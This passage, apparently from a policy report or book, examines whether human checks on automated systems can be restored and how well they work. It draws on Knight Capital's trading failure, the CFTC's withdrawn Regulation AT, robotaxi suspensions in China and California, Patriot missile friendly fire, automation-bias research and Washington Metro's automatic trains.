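Knight used a program called a router to split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, a counter stopped it after ten. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer had all 1,000 shares.

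In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician copies the new code to seven of eight servers and misses the eighth. Nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending staff emails that mention the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
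| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Customers' orders switch on Power Peg on the eighth server, which buys and sells without stopping. |
| Around the opening | Senior staff see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. They can't quickly tell where it comes from. |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router is still trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too. |
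| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

The 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors got better or worse prices by accident.

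Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The SEC objected that Knight had used human monitoring where the rule required an automatic block. Adding more people to watch the screen would probably not have saved Knight.

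The SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the episode by checking that all eight servers had the new code. The installation took days, which left plenty of time for such a check. Staff also needed clear instructions on when to disconnect the router, because they spent the 45 minutes trying to repair it while it traded.

The chief executive's certification did not help either. In March 2012 he had signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. He had not noticed the difference. The SEC penalised the firm but not him. In October 2013, in the first case brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost (SEC 2013).

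The failure shows that the rule did not guarantee compliance. It is weaker evidence against the limits themselves, since Knight had not installed the relevant ones. It also suggests that cutting checks does not always benefit a firm, since Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year. Robodebt's false debts fell on welfare recipients, whereas a broker whose program goes wrong loses its own money first. Brokers therefore have an incentive to want controls, and a welfare department or an insurer may lack that incentive.

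### Why the futures regulator gave up its rule

In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a proposal its members had approved unanimously. The proposal would have required limits on orders at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have made some trading firms register with the agency for the first time and let the agency obtain their source code without a subpoena.

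The industry objected to almost every part of the proposal. In November 2016 the CFTC reduced the three points to two and modified the other requirements, but the objections continued. The CFTC voted three to two to drop the proposal in June 2020, and in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) it specifically rejected the registration and source code requirements.

The CFTC withdrew Reg AT and instead adopted three principles, set out in its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020). They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the agency about significant disruptions. The proposal drew on extensive discussions with members of the industry's trade association, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020).

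Heath Tarbert, who chaired the CFTC, argued that Regulation AT would have kept a 2015 list of controls in place while volumes and computing power grew, and that exchanges understand their own systems better than a regulator does. Rostin Behnam, who voted against him, replied that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. Brian Quintenz, who voted with Tarbert, agreed that they "merely" wrote existing practice into a rule, but thought this was enough because exchanges already had good reasons to prevent failures.

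Both sides could cite the events of autumn 2019, when message volume in one interest rate future rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties and cut off repeat offenders without waiting for the CFTC. Behnam thought the exchange had acted properly but that limits on messages could have prevented the episode.

Several differences may explain why the SEC got its rule and the CFTC did not. The SEC asked for less. It already supervised the brokers, and it did not ask for anyone's code. A trading firm's code is its most valuable property, and Quintenz called the CFTC's attempt to obtain it without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional". The SEC also moved faster, proposing its rule in January 2010 and adopting it six months after the Flash Crash. The CFTC published Regulation AT more than five years after the crash.

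The source code demand explains the anger better than it explains the outcome. As Behnam pointed out, the CFTC could have dropped that demand and kept the limits. But by 2020 the agency had a new majority that preferred broad principles. The slow start probably mattered most, because it gave opponents time to outlast the members who had proposed the rule.

Futures exchanges also had less need of a common rule. A futures contract usually trades on one exchange, which can pause trading without sending orders elsewhere, as CME did in 2010. The same shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, so a pause works only if all of them observe it. In this case, competition gave firms a reason to accept regulation, and the stock exchanges submitted the price bands for approval. Futures still had limits after the CFTC's retreat because a 2012 regulation already required exchanges to have risk controls.

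### Is a limit set in advance a human check?

People can now set limits before trading starts and look at what is happening during pauses, and a named executive has to answer for the controls, but people did not get back the decision to buy or sell.

These can reasonably be called human checks, because a broker's staff can lower a limit or disconnect a customer at any time, and an investor can cancel an order during a pause. The limits also meet Baum and Laux's condition that someone can revisit limits set in advance while the system is in service. The market access rule was a partial reversal, because it gave brokers back a control that some had given up to their customers.

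The objection to these controls is that nobody examines any particular trade. A limit catches only the errors that its designer expected. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap did not cover the orders that went wrong, which arrived before the market opened. Trading programs can send new orders during a pause, so trading may resume at a price nobody has thought about. An executive's signature can easily become a formality, as it did at Knight. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, tries to prevent this in its *Market Access Rule* guidance, which asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the results in the certification.

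A limit is a human check if, in practice, someone understands it, can change it and knows when to shut the system down. The price bands are closer to a repair, except when an exchange official decides on a pause or people use one to reconsider their orders. By this standard, people need a slow-moving domain to approve or override single decisions, but not for every form of control. Relying on limits may still be less risky in markets than in most other domains, because exchanges can cancel some bad trades and money can make up for many of the others.

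## Do foreign rivals stop regulators from acting?

American limits on automated trading apply to every broker that connects to an American exchange, including those with foreign customers. Regulators can't always reach a firm's competitors so easily. In the two-firm example, each firm would have earned 8 without a penalty. A penalty on A alone left A earning 6 with its human check and B earning 13 without one. If A is a home firm and B a foreign one, the regulator has cost the home firm 2 and raised the foreign firm's earnings by 5.

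This assumes that the regulator has no power over B at all. Usually it has some, because B wants to sell in the regulator's territory. Suppose instead that the rule covers everything either firm sells in the home market, and nothing sold abroad. Both firms then keep the check at home, where profits run at 10. Abroad, the result depends on whether A can leave the check out. An insurer can staff its claims offices differently in each country, but a carmaker may have to build one car for all of them. If A has to keep the check everywhere and B drops it abroad, A's profits there run at 6. With *h* as the share of business in the home market, A earns:

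10*h* + 6(1 − *h*) = 6 + 4*h*

This is more than the 8 it would earn without any rule only if over half the business is at home.

| Share of business at home | A, keeping the check everywhere | B, in that case | A, if both drop the check abroad | Either firm, with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 12.25 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 50% | 8 | 11.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 9 | 10.75 | 9.5 | 8 |

Even in the bottom row, A earns less than B if A keeps the check everywhere, and B can spend the difference on research. A government that wants its own firms to lead an industry may therefore oppose a rule that would leave those firms better off.

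Chinese and American companies are competing to sell driverless taxis to the rest of the world, yet regulators in both countries have taken the taxis off the road.

### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Some stranded passengers on main roads. The police thought a system fault was the likely cause and reported no injuries.

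The cars had an emergency button that connects the passenger to a person. One passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) got through in less than 20 seconds. Another said that the system had cut off every emergency call and that it took more than 20 calls to customer service to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). An industry insider suggested that the cars had stopped as a precaution, which is what designers intend when a driverless car can't continue safely. Stopping makes sense for one car, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block a city's traffic and probably need more rescuers than the company has on duty.

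Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan. At a meeting on 14 April, three ministries told local authorities to inspect their own robotaxi programmes and correct any problems, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Under the freeze, companies could not add cars, start new trials or expand to another city. The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

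Officials used one human check in the freeze, the permit to operate. They stopped fleets from growing but did not put a person in charge of any car already on the road. Wuhan may have gone further. When Baidu's cars reappeared there in early July, residents filmed some with safety drivers inside, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). A safety driver can take the controls, so this partly restored human control, though nobody has published how many cars had one or for how long.

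The national review ended in late June, and by late July regulators were issuing permits again in some cities. In early August, people in three Wuhan districts could order a Baidu robotaxi. The service ran only on simpler roads away from the busy centre, and some users waited a long time without getting a car. By early September neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause of the failure, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had fixed it.

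### Did rivalry with America shorten the freeze?

The Star interprets the return of permits as a sign that China was again prioritizing advanced technology in its competition with the United States. That is plausible, because officials in Shenzhen evidently did not expect a long halt. On 25 May, during the freeze, Shenzhen revised its law to prepare for driverless taxis across the whole city, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

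But the permits may have returned because the review was over. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. American competition did not prevent either freeze. The 2026 freeze came without a public monopoly, a known court challenge or a reported injury, so none of these is necessary for a government to use its permit powers.

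The freeze did fairly little commercial harm. Existing fleets outside Wuhan kept earning money, and Chinese firms could not gain on one another by obtaining new permits. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had no service in China that could take passengers from them. The freeze also did not keep Baidu out of foreign markets. The company began road tests in Switzerland in June and in London on 28 July, before customers in Wuhan could reliably order a car again. The London cars carry safety staff, and public rides depend on regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

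China was therefore willing to interrupt a strategic industry for about three months. Its permanent rules are better evidence of whether it would accept a lasting disadvantage. In August 2026 it published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within their operating area, and Level 3 cars, which sometimes ask a person to take over. Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether that person is ready, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Both kinds must have safe procedures for switching automated driving off. This protects a form of override, although a passenger in a driverless robotaxi may not be able to do much with it.

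A draft traffic law, which legislators first considered on 25 August, would also punish the manufacturer for offences committed while a car is driving itself. A manufacturer that blames something else would have to prove it.

These requirements may put Chinese exporters at less of a disadvantage than they seem to. A UN agency adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June, with China's support, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If other countries apply similar rules, a Chinese carmaker that builds the checks into every car will compete abroad with carmakers that must do the same.

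### What happened to Cruise

California dealt with a robotaxi company more severely. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

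The suspension did more than the Chinese permit freeze, because it allowed Cruise to keep testing in California only with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. In 2024 it brought cars back to a few cities with people behind the wheel, and that November it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. In December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

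After the regulator restored a check at Cruise, its rival Waymo kept its permits, expanded and took the market. This only superficially fits the competitive-displacement argument, because Waymo was American, needed permits from the same department, and had not gained its lead by dropping a check that Cruise kept. Cruise lost its permits after an accident and its handling of the investigation, which suggests that carelessness, as well as caution, can make a firm fall behind its rivals.

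The suspension still left the United States with one fewer serious competitor to the Chinese companies. The department probably found this easier to accept because it was responsible for road safety in California, not for American exports. China's industry ministry regulates robotaxis but also wants the industry to grow, so it had more reason to keep its freeze short.

### Foreign carmakers under Chinese rules

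China has also tightened its rules for cars that still need a driver at all times. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and killed three people. The car had been in an assisted driving mode and hit a concrete pole at 97 kilometres an hour, seconds after the driver took over, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

At a meeting on 16 April, China's industry ministry told nearly 60 carmakers' representatives to stop using terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements. Carmakers also needed approval before testing features on customers' cars or sending those cars software updates, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

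This process began before the crash. The ministry had issued a notice on driver assistance and software updates on 25 February, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. It had also begun work on a mandatory standard in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The crash may have made the rules stricter or brought them forward, but we can't tell from these dates how much.

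The finished standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), the April 2026 draft required cars to monitor their drivers. A driver who too often let go of the wheel or looked away from the road could not switch the system back on for a set period. The driver was already legally in charge, so the aim was to turn a nominal check into a real one, as American regulators had tried to do with foreclosure affidavits. The approach has limits, since the Xiaomi driver took over and still hit the pole.

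Foreign firms gain no advantage from this standard, because it also applies to the cars they sell in China. Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Toyota helped to draft it, alongside Xiaomi and other Chinese companies. Tesla had already dropped the literal Chinese translation of "Full Self-Driving" in March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* (2025). About 70 per cent of new cars in China now have driver assistance, so the standard affects most of the market. However, carmakers may all prefer a lenient standard, which is a weakness of letting so many of them write it.

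Many countries used this power at once against the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, even though this was bound to benefit Boeing's European rival, Airbus. China acted first, and the American regulator was among the last. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash and said it had been waiting for evidence that linked the two, though concern for Boeing might also explain the delay. Whatever its motives, it could not have kept the plane flying in other countries' airspace. Before it lifted its grounding order in November 2020, Boeing had to restore the pilots' override by limiting the software so that they could always overpower it.

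### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

American commanders brought back human approval for the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after the system shot down two friendly aircraft. They did this even though no regulator has authority over both sides in a war, and a force that waits for a person to approve each shot may be hit before it fires.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot (approval), and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (override). Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in the memoir *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army's guidance ruled out automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. In 1991 the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they arrived too fast for people to control each step of the response.

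The competitive-displacement argument fits the case so far, because a faster threat led the Army to remove a human check. The people who might have restored it also fell out of practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

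On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. Commanders then had crews put their launchers on standby so that there would be a second check before any shot, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this was enough for a launcher to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The standby rule had made firing depend on a human order, but the officer did not know or had forgotten that his order would also approve the shot.

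The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing any shot without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A similar restriction was still in place in 2017. The Air Force was a higher command rather than an outside regulator, so this reversal only loosely fits the definition. But the crews had to obey the Air Force, whereas the Australian government could ignore the Ombudsman.

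American Patriot units had fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared those nine missiles with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It concluded that the "largely automatic" procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended more human control. Along with automation, the Board blamed poor communications and an unreliable electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft.

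The number of incoming missiles matters because approval takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that for every ten incoming missiles, waiting for approval lets through one that automatic fire would have stopped, and that this missile kills ten people. The check then causes an average of one death per incoming missile. If it also prevents three deaths from friendly fire, as many as occurred in 2003, it saves lives overall only when the enemy launches fewer than three missiles.

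After the Air Force imposed its rule, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley calls this lucky, since approval would often have come too late. The human check returned during a war, but when the enemy could no longer exploit the delay it caused. A commander who expected hundreds of missiles would have had a strong reason to leave the system in automatic mode.

The Army also made slower changes, adding oversight of decisions to fire and teaching crews to question the system's identification of targets. But training did not become much longer. In a report for fiscal year 2010, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. Air Force approval does not entirely solve this problem, because whoever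 approves a shot may be relying on the same mistaken track.

### Three kinds of foreign rival

When people say a country can't require human checks because of foreign competition, they may mean foreign sellers in its own market, competitors in export markets or a military enemy. The evidence is different for each.

Foreign sellers are the weakest reason for regulators not to act. A government that can keep a product out can also let it in only if it has a human check. The United States went further in January 2025, when it adopted a rule that bans certain Chinese software in connected cars on national security grounds, starting with 2027 models. A small country has less bargaining power, because a seller may stay out of its market rather than redesign the product. This is seldom a problem for China, the European Union or the United States.

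Export competition is a more serious obstacle, because a regulator can't impose its rule on rivals' sales in other countries. The cost to a firm depends on how much it sells abroad, whether it can omit the check from those sales and what the importing countries require. The robotaxi cases hardly test this. Baidu kept expanding abroad during the freeze, and General Motors gave up Cruise in a market where the main competitor was American. Boeing lost orders to Airbus because its plane had crashed, not because pilots got their override back. None of these cases involved a government keeping an expensive check for years while its exporters lost customers to foreign firms without one.

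Military rivalry is the strongest reason to expect that checks will not return, since nobody can fine an enemy for removing them. The Patriot case shows that a force may still restore a check when the machine kills the force's own people. If the errors had killed only Iraqi civilians, the Air Force would have had much less military reason to intervene. Two rivals could agree by treaty to require human approval, but compliance would be very hard to verify with a system like Patriot, because the crew can turn the approval requirement on or off with a switch.

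## Were the restored checks real, and did they last?

A restored check protects people only if someone can tell when the machine is wrong. An Air Force officer who approved a Patriot shot, for example, could be misled by the same false track as the crew. The check also has to last, at least until the machine is safe without it.

### The case against human oversight

Governments often defend an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that rely on this idea. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

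Green thinks people oversee algorithms too badly for any of these policies to work. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm would have released. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

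Policies that call for "meaningful" human oversight usually expect reviewers to understand the system and to be free to disagree with it. But people who are given an explanation for a recommendation may trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences. When it does, it has to be accurate, and a judge's discretion can't make it more accurate.

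Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

Green doesn't want to leave decisions to the machine. He would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Australia's aged care tool would probably not have met these requirements, since nobody had trialled its algorithm before the rollout.

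### How badly do people oversee machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little independent thought. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Despite their training, the doctors in that group averaged 73 per cent diagnostic accuracy, against 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

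Experience offers some protection. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
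| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the gap may reflect harder images, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Other research is less discouraging. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, that compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no general tendency to follow the algorithm more. This doesn't prove that oversight works, since people may trust experts too much as well, but it does suggest that machines are not uniquely hard to contradict.

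Studies of real decisions also give Green's critics some support. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found they overrode many erroneous scores. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Michigan's fraud accusations were also wrong less often when staff helped make them, though those cases may have been easier.

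These results are compatible with Green's evidence. In many of the experiments he cites, people review a machine's prediction using much the same facts as the machine, which often predicts better than they do. People have a better chance of improving on the prediction when they have information the machine lacks. Allegheny's staff had details from the caller, and an officer checking a Robodebt calculation could have asked for payslips. Green's critique therefore applies less to a full reversal, in which staff investigate the case themselves, than to a change that only requires them to sign off on the machine's answer.

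### How to recognise a nominal check

An auditor who suspects that a check is nominal can ask four questions:

- **Time:** Does the reviewer have long enough to read the case? An employee who signs a foreclosure affidavit every minute does not.
- **Information:** Can the reviewer see evidence other than the machine's result?
- **Authority:** Can the reviewer replace the result without anyone else's permission and without being punished for it? Australia's aged care assessors can't.
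- **Disagreement:** How often does the reviewer change the result, and how often is the change an improvement?

The disagreement rate is the hardest measure to interpret. European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people almost always agree with the machine. Green replies that a system which needs constant correction should be improved or withdrawn. Both points are right, because a low rate can come from a lazy reviewer or a good machine, and a high rate can come from a careful reviewer or a bad machine.

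Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of a machine's errors but also spoils 5 per cent of its correct results. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases when the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and when it is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 45 | 49 |
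| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |
| Disagreement rate | 10.5% | 6.1% |

The same person improves the worse machine's results and nearly triples the better machine's errors. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors only when:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

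Here the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent. An auditor can estimate *c* and *f* by slipping in cases with known answers. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. The American insurance rules require a doctor to review only refusals, so a doctor who wrongly overturns one costs the insurer money but doesn't deny anyone care. Such a check can be worth keeping even if it increases the total number of errors.

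### Why Washington's trains stopped driving themselves

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train running in automatic mode hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. Metro soon had operators drive every train by hand.

*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) attributes the crash to a faulty track circuit. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. A track circuit sends a signal through a stretch of rail. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a missing signal means that the track is occupied. Near Fort Totten, a stray signal travelled through the equipment racks to the receiver and made an occupied track appear empty. The control system then sent the next train a command to proceed at 55 miles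 an hour.

Driving by hand did not remove this danger, because the same circuits keep trains apart in both modes. The operator of the stopped train had been driving by hand, against the rules, because he didn't trust the automatic system to stop properly at stations, and the circuit still failed to detect his train. The operator behind him pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to stop.

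Control centre staff were nominally a check on the track circuits. The faulty circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days, but the system produced about 8,000 circuit alarms a week, which cleared automatically. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to see the collision coming. After the crash, Metro's engineers began reviewing data from all 3,000 circuits twice a day for signs of undetected trains. This review addressed the cause more directly than manual driving did.

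An operator can still catch such a fault if there is enough time. In 2005, the same kind of failure had nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station, but operators saw the train ahead and braked.

Randy Clarke, Metro's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the crash had nothing to do with the automatic driving system, which he wanted to restore (ABC News, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, 2026). He is right about the cause. The return to manual driving removed the wrong part of the automation, yet it lasted 15 years.

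### How the commission tested the return

By 2024 Metro had a stronger regulator. The NTSB had called the 2009 oversight body ineffective and noted that it lacked authority. Its successor, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), must agree before Metro can activate any project the commission has chosen for in-depth review (WMSC 2026).

The commission agreed to automatic driving on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, on the Yellow and Green lines on 20 May 2025 and on the other three lines on 12 June, according to the WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026). The whole system had it by 15 June. Operators remain in the cab, where they watch the track and close the doors. They don't use automatic mode when the weather is bad, trains share a single track or people are working on the tracks, according to *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) by WMATA, the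 authority that runs Metro.

Metro waited longer than it wanted between the first two approvals. The commission's April meeting minutes list 217 station overruns in automatic mode since December, against 21 in manual mode (WMSC 2025). In a station overrun, the train stops too far along the platform or misses it. The counts are hard to compare without the number of stops in each mode, but the whole system had only 144 overruns in 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*.

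The commission refused to let automatic driving expand to other lines. It worried that an overrunning train could hit a track worker, or that passengers might not be able to leave through all the doors in an emergency. In WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), Clarke called overruns a reliability issue rather than a safety issue and said the Red Line had 30 in April. The rule against automatic mode near track workers reduces the most serious risk, but only if controllers and operators follow it, so the commission had good reason to ask for proof.

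The WMSC asked Metro to analyse the overruns, show how it would protect track workers and check that staff were following the rules, according to the minutes of the May meeting (WMSC 2025). It also wanted evidence that Metro was disabling a button that let operators cancel a station stop. Metro finished disabling the button on its older cars in early May, according to WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025). In this case, removing an override was a sensible way to reduce errors, because operators had caused many of the overruns by using the button incorrectly.

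The commission relented after about six weeks, once Metro showed it was complying with the safety measures (WMSC 2025). Metro told riders in June that overruns had fallen by 70 per cent since the initial rollout. A year later, it was averaging 7.5 overruns a day, according to WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026). That rate equals about 2,700 a year, or 19 times the 2023 total if Metro counts them in the same way. New software has helped, but in June 2026 commissioners doubted that it would prevent every overrun (WMSC 2026).

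However, WMATA reports that the average trip is now 1.5 minutes shorter and that the operating cost per mile has fallen from $13.25 to $12.38. Metro raised its top speeds at the same time, so the shorter trips aren't due to automatic driving alone. No train in automatic mode has passed a red signal since the systemwide launch. Passing a red signal is more dangerous than most overruns because the train may enter track that another train is using.

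People driving trains have continued to pass red signals, 12 times in 2025 and six times in the first 98 days of 2026, according to the WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026). Some of these cases happened in rail yards, where automatic driving isn't available, so the totals don't fairly compare human drivers with automatic driving. The commission calls the increase statistically significant, but even if the 2025 rate hadn't changed, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of six or more cases in 98 days.

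The inspection also shows how people can misuse an override. On 18 February 2026, four trains lost their speed signals at Capitol South station. A controller told the operators to switch off automatic protection, which normally stops a train before it reaches danger. With the protection off, Metro's rules required passengers to leave and the train to stay below 15 miles an hour unless the controller authorised a higher speed. The controller gave both of these instructions to the first train's operator but gave neither to the operators of the next three. Two days later, an operator elsewhere passed a red signal while driving too fast with the protection off.

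Operators seem to make routine switches to manual driving reliably. All five trains in the WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) switched before entering a single-track section, though five is a small sample. These regular switches also keep operators in practice.

### The check that BART replaced

San Francisco's BART railway had a similar problem decades earlier. It opened with automatic trains in September 1972. On 2 October, a faulty component made one of them speed up instead of slowing down, and it ran off the end of the track at Fremont. BART's track circuits also sometimes failed to detect trains. California's utilities regulator required staff to keep trains apart by telephone, letting a train leave a station only after the one ahead had cleared the next station.

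Unlike manual driving in Washington, this check addressed the detection fault, but it also limited how many trains BART could run. BART later replaced the human check with computers that record where each train was and treat it as still there until another circuit detects it. This gave automatic operation a safeguard it had lacked in 1972. According to the NTSB, Washington's control system did not keep such a record in 2009.

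### Bans that loosened and a product that moved on

Some American cities have banned police from using facial recognition, which leaves people to identify suspects. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the council let police use the technology to look for suspects in violent offences. Officers needed a supervisor's approval and could not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone.

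New Orleans police did not follow even these looser rules. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that they had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for about two years. The rules allowed searches for particular suspects, not continuous scanning of people in the street. The council had replaced a ban, which is fairly easy to enforce, with conditions that required someone to monitor every use.

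Virginia also reversed its restrictions. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission, but a year later it let them use systems that had scored at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests. This reversal looks more like a response to better technology, although a system that does well on test photographs may do worse on blurred security footage.

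In a 2024 settlement with the man its officers had wrongly arrested, Detroit, by contrast, agreed to limit its use of facial recognition. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match or go straight from a match to a photo line-up. They now need independent evidence, which gives them some of the information that a real check requires.

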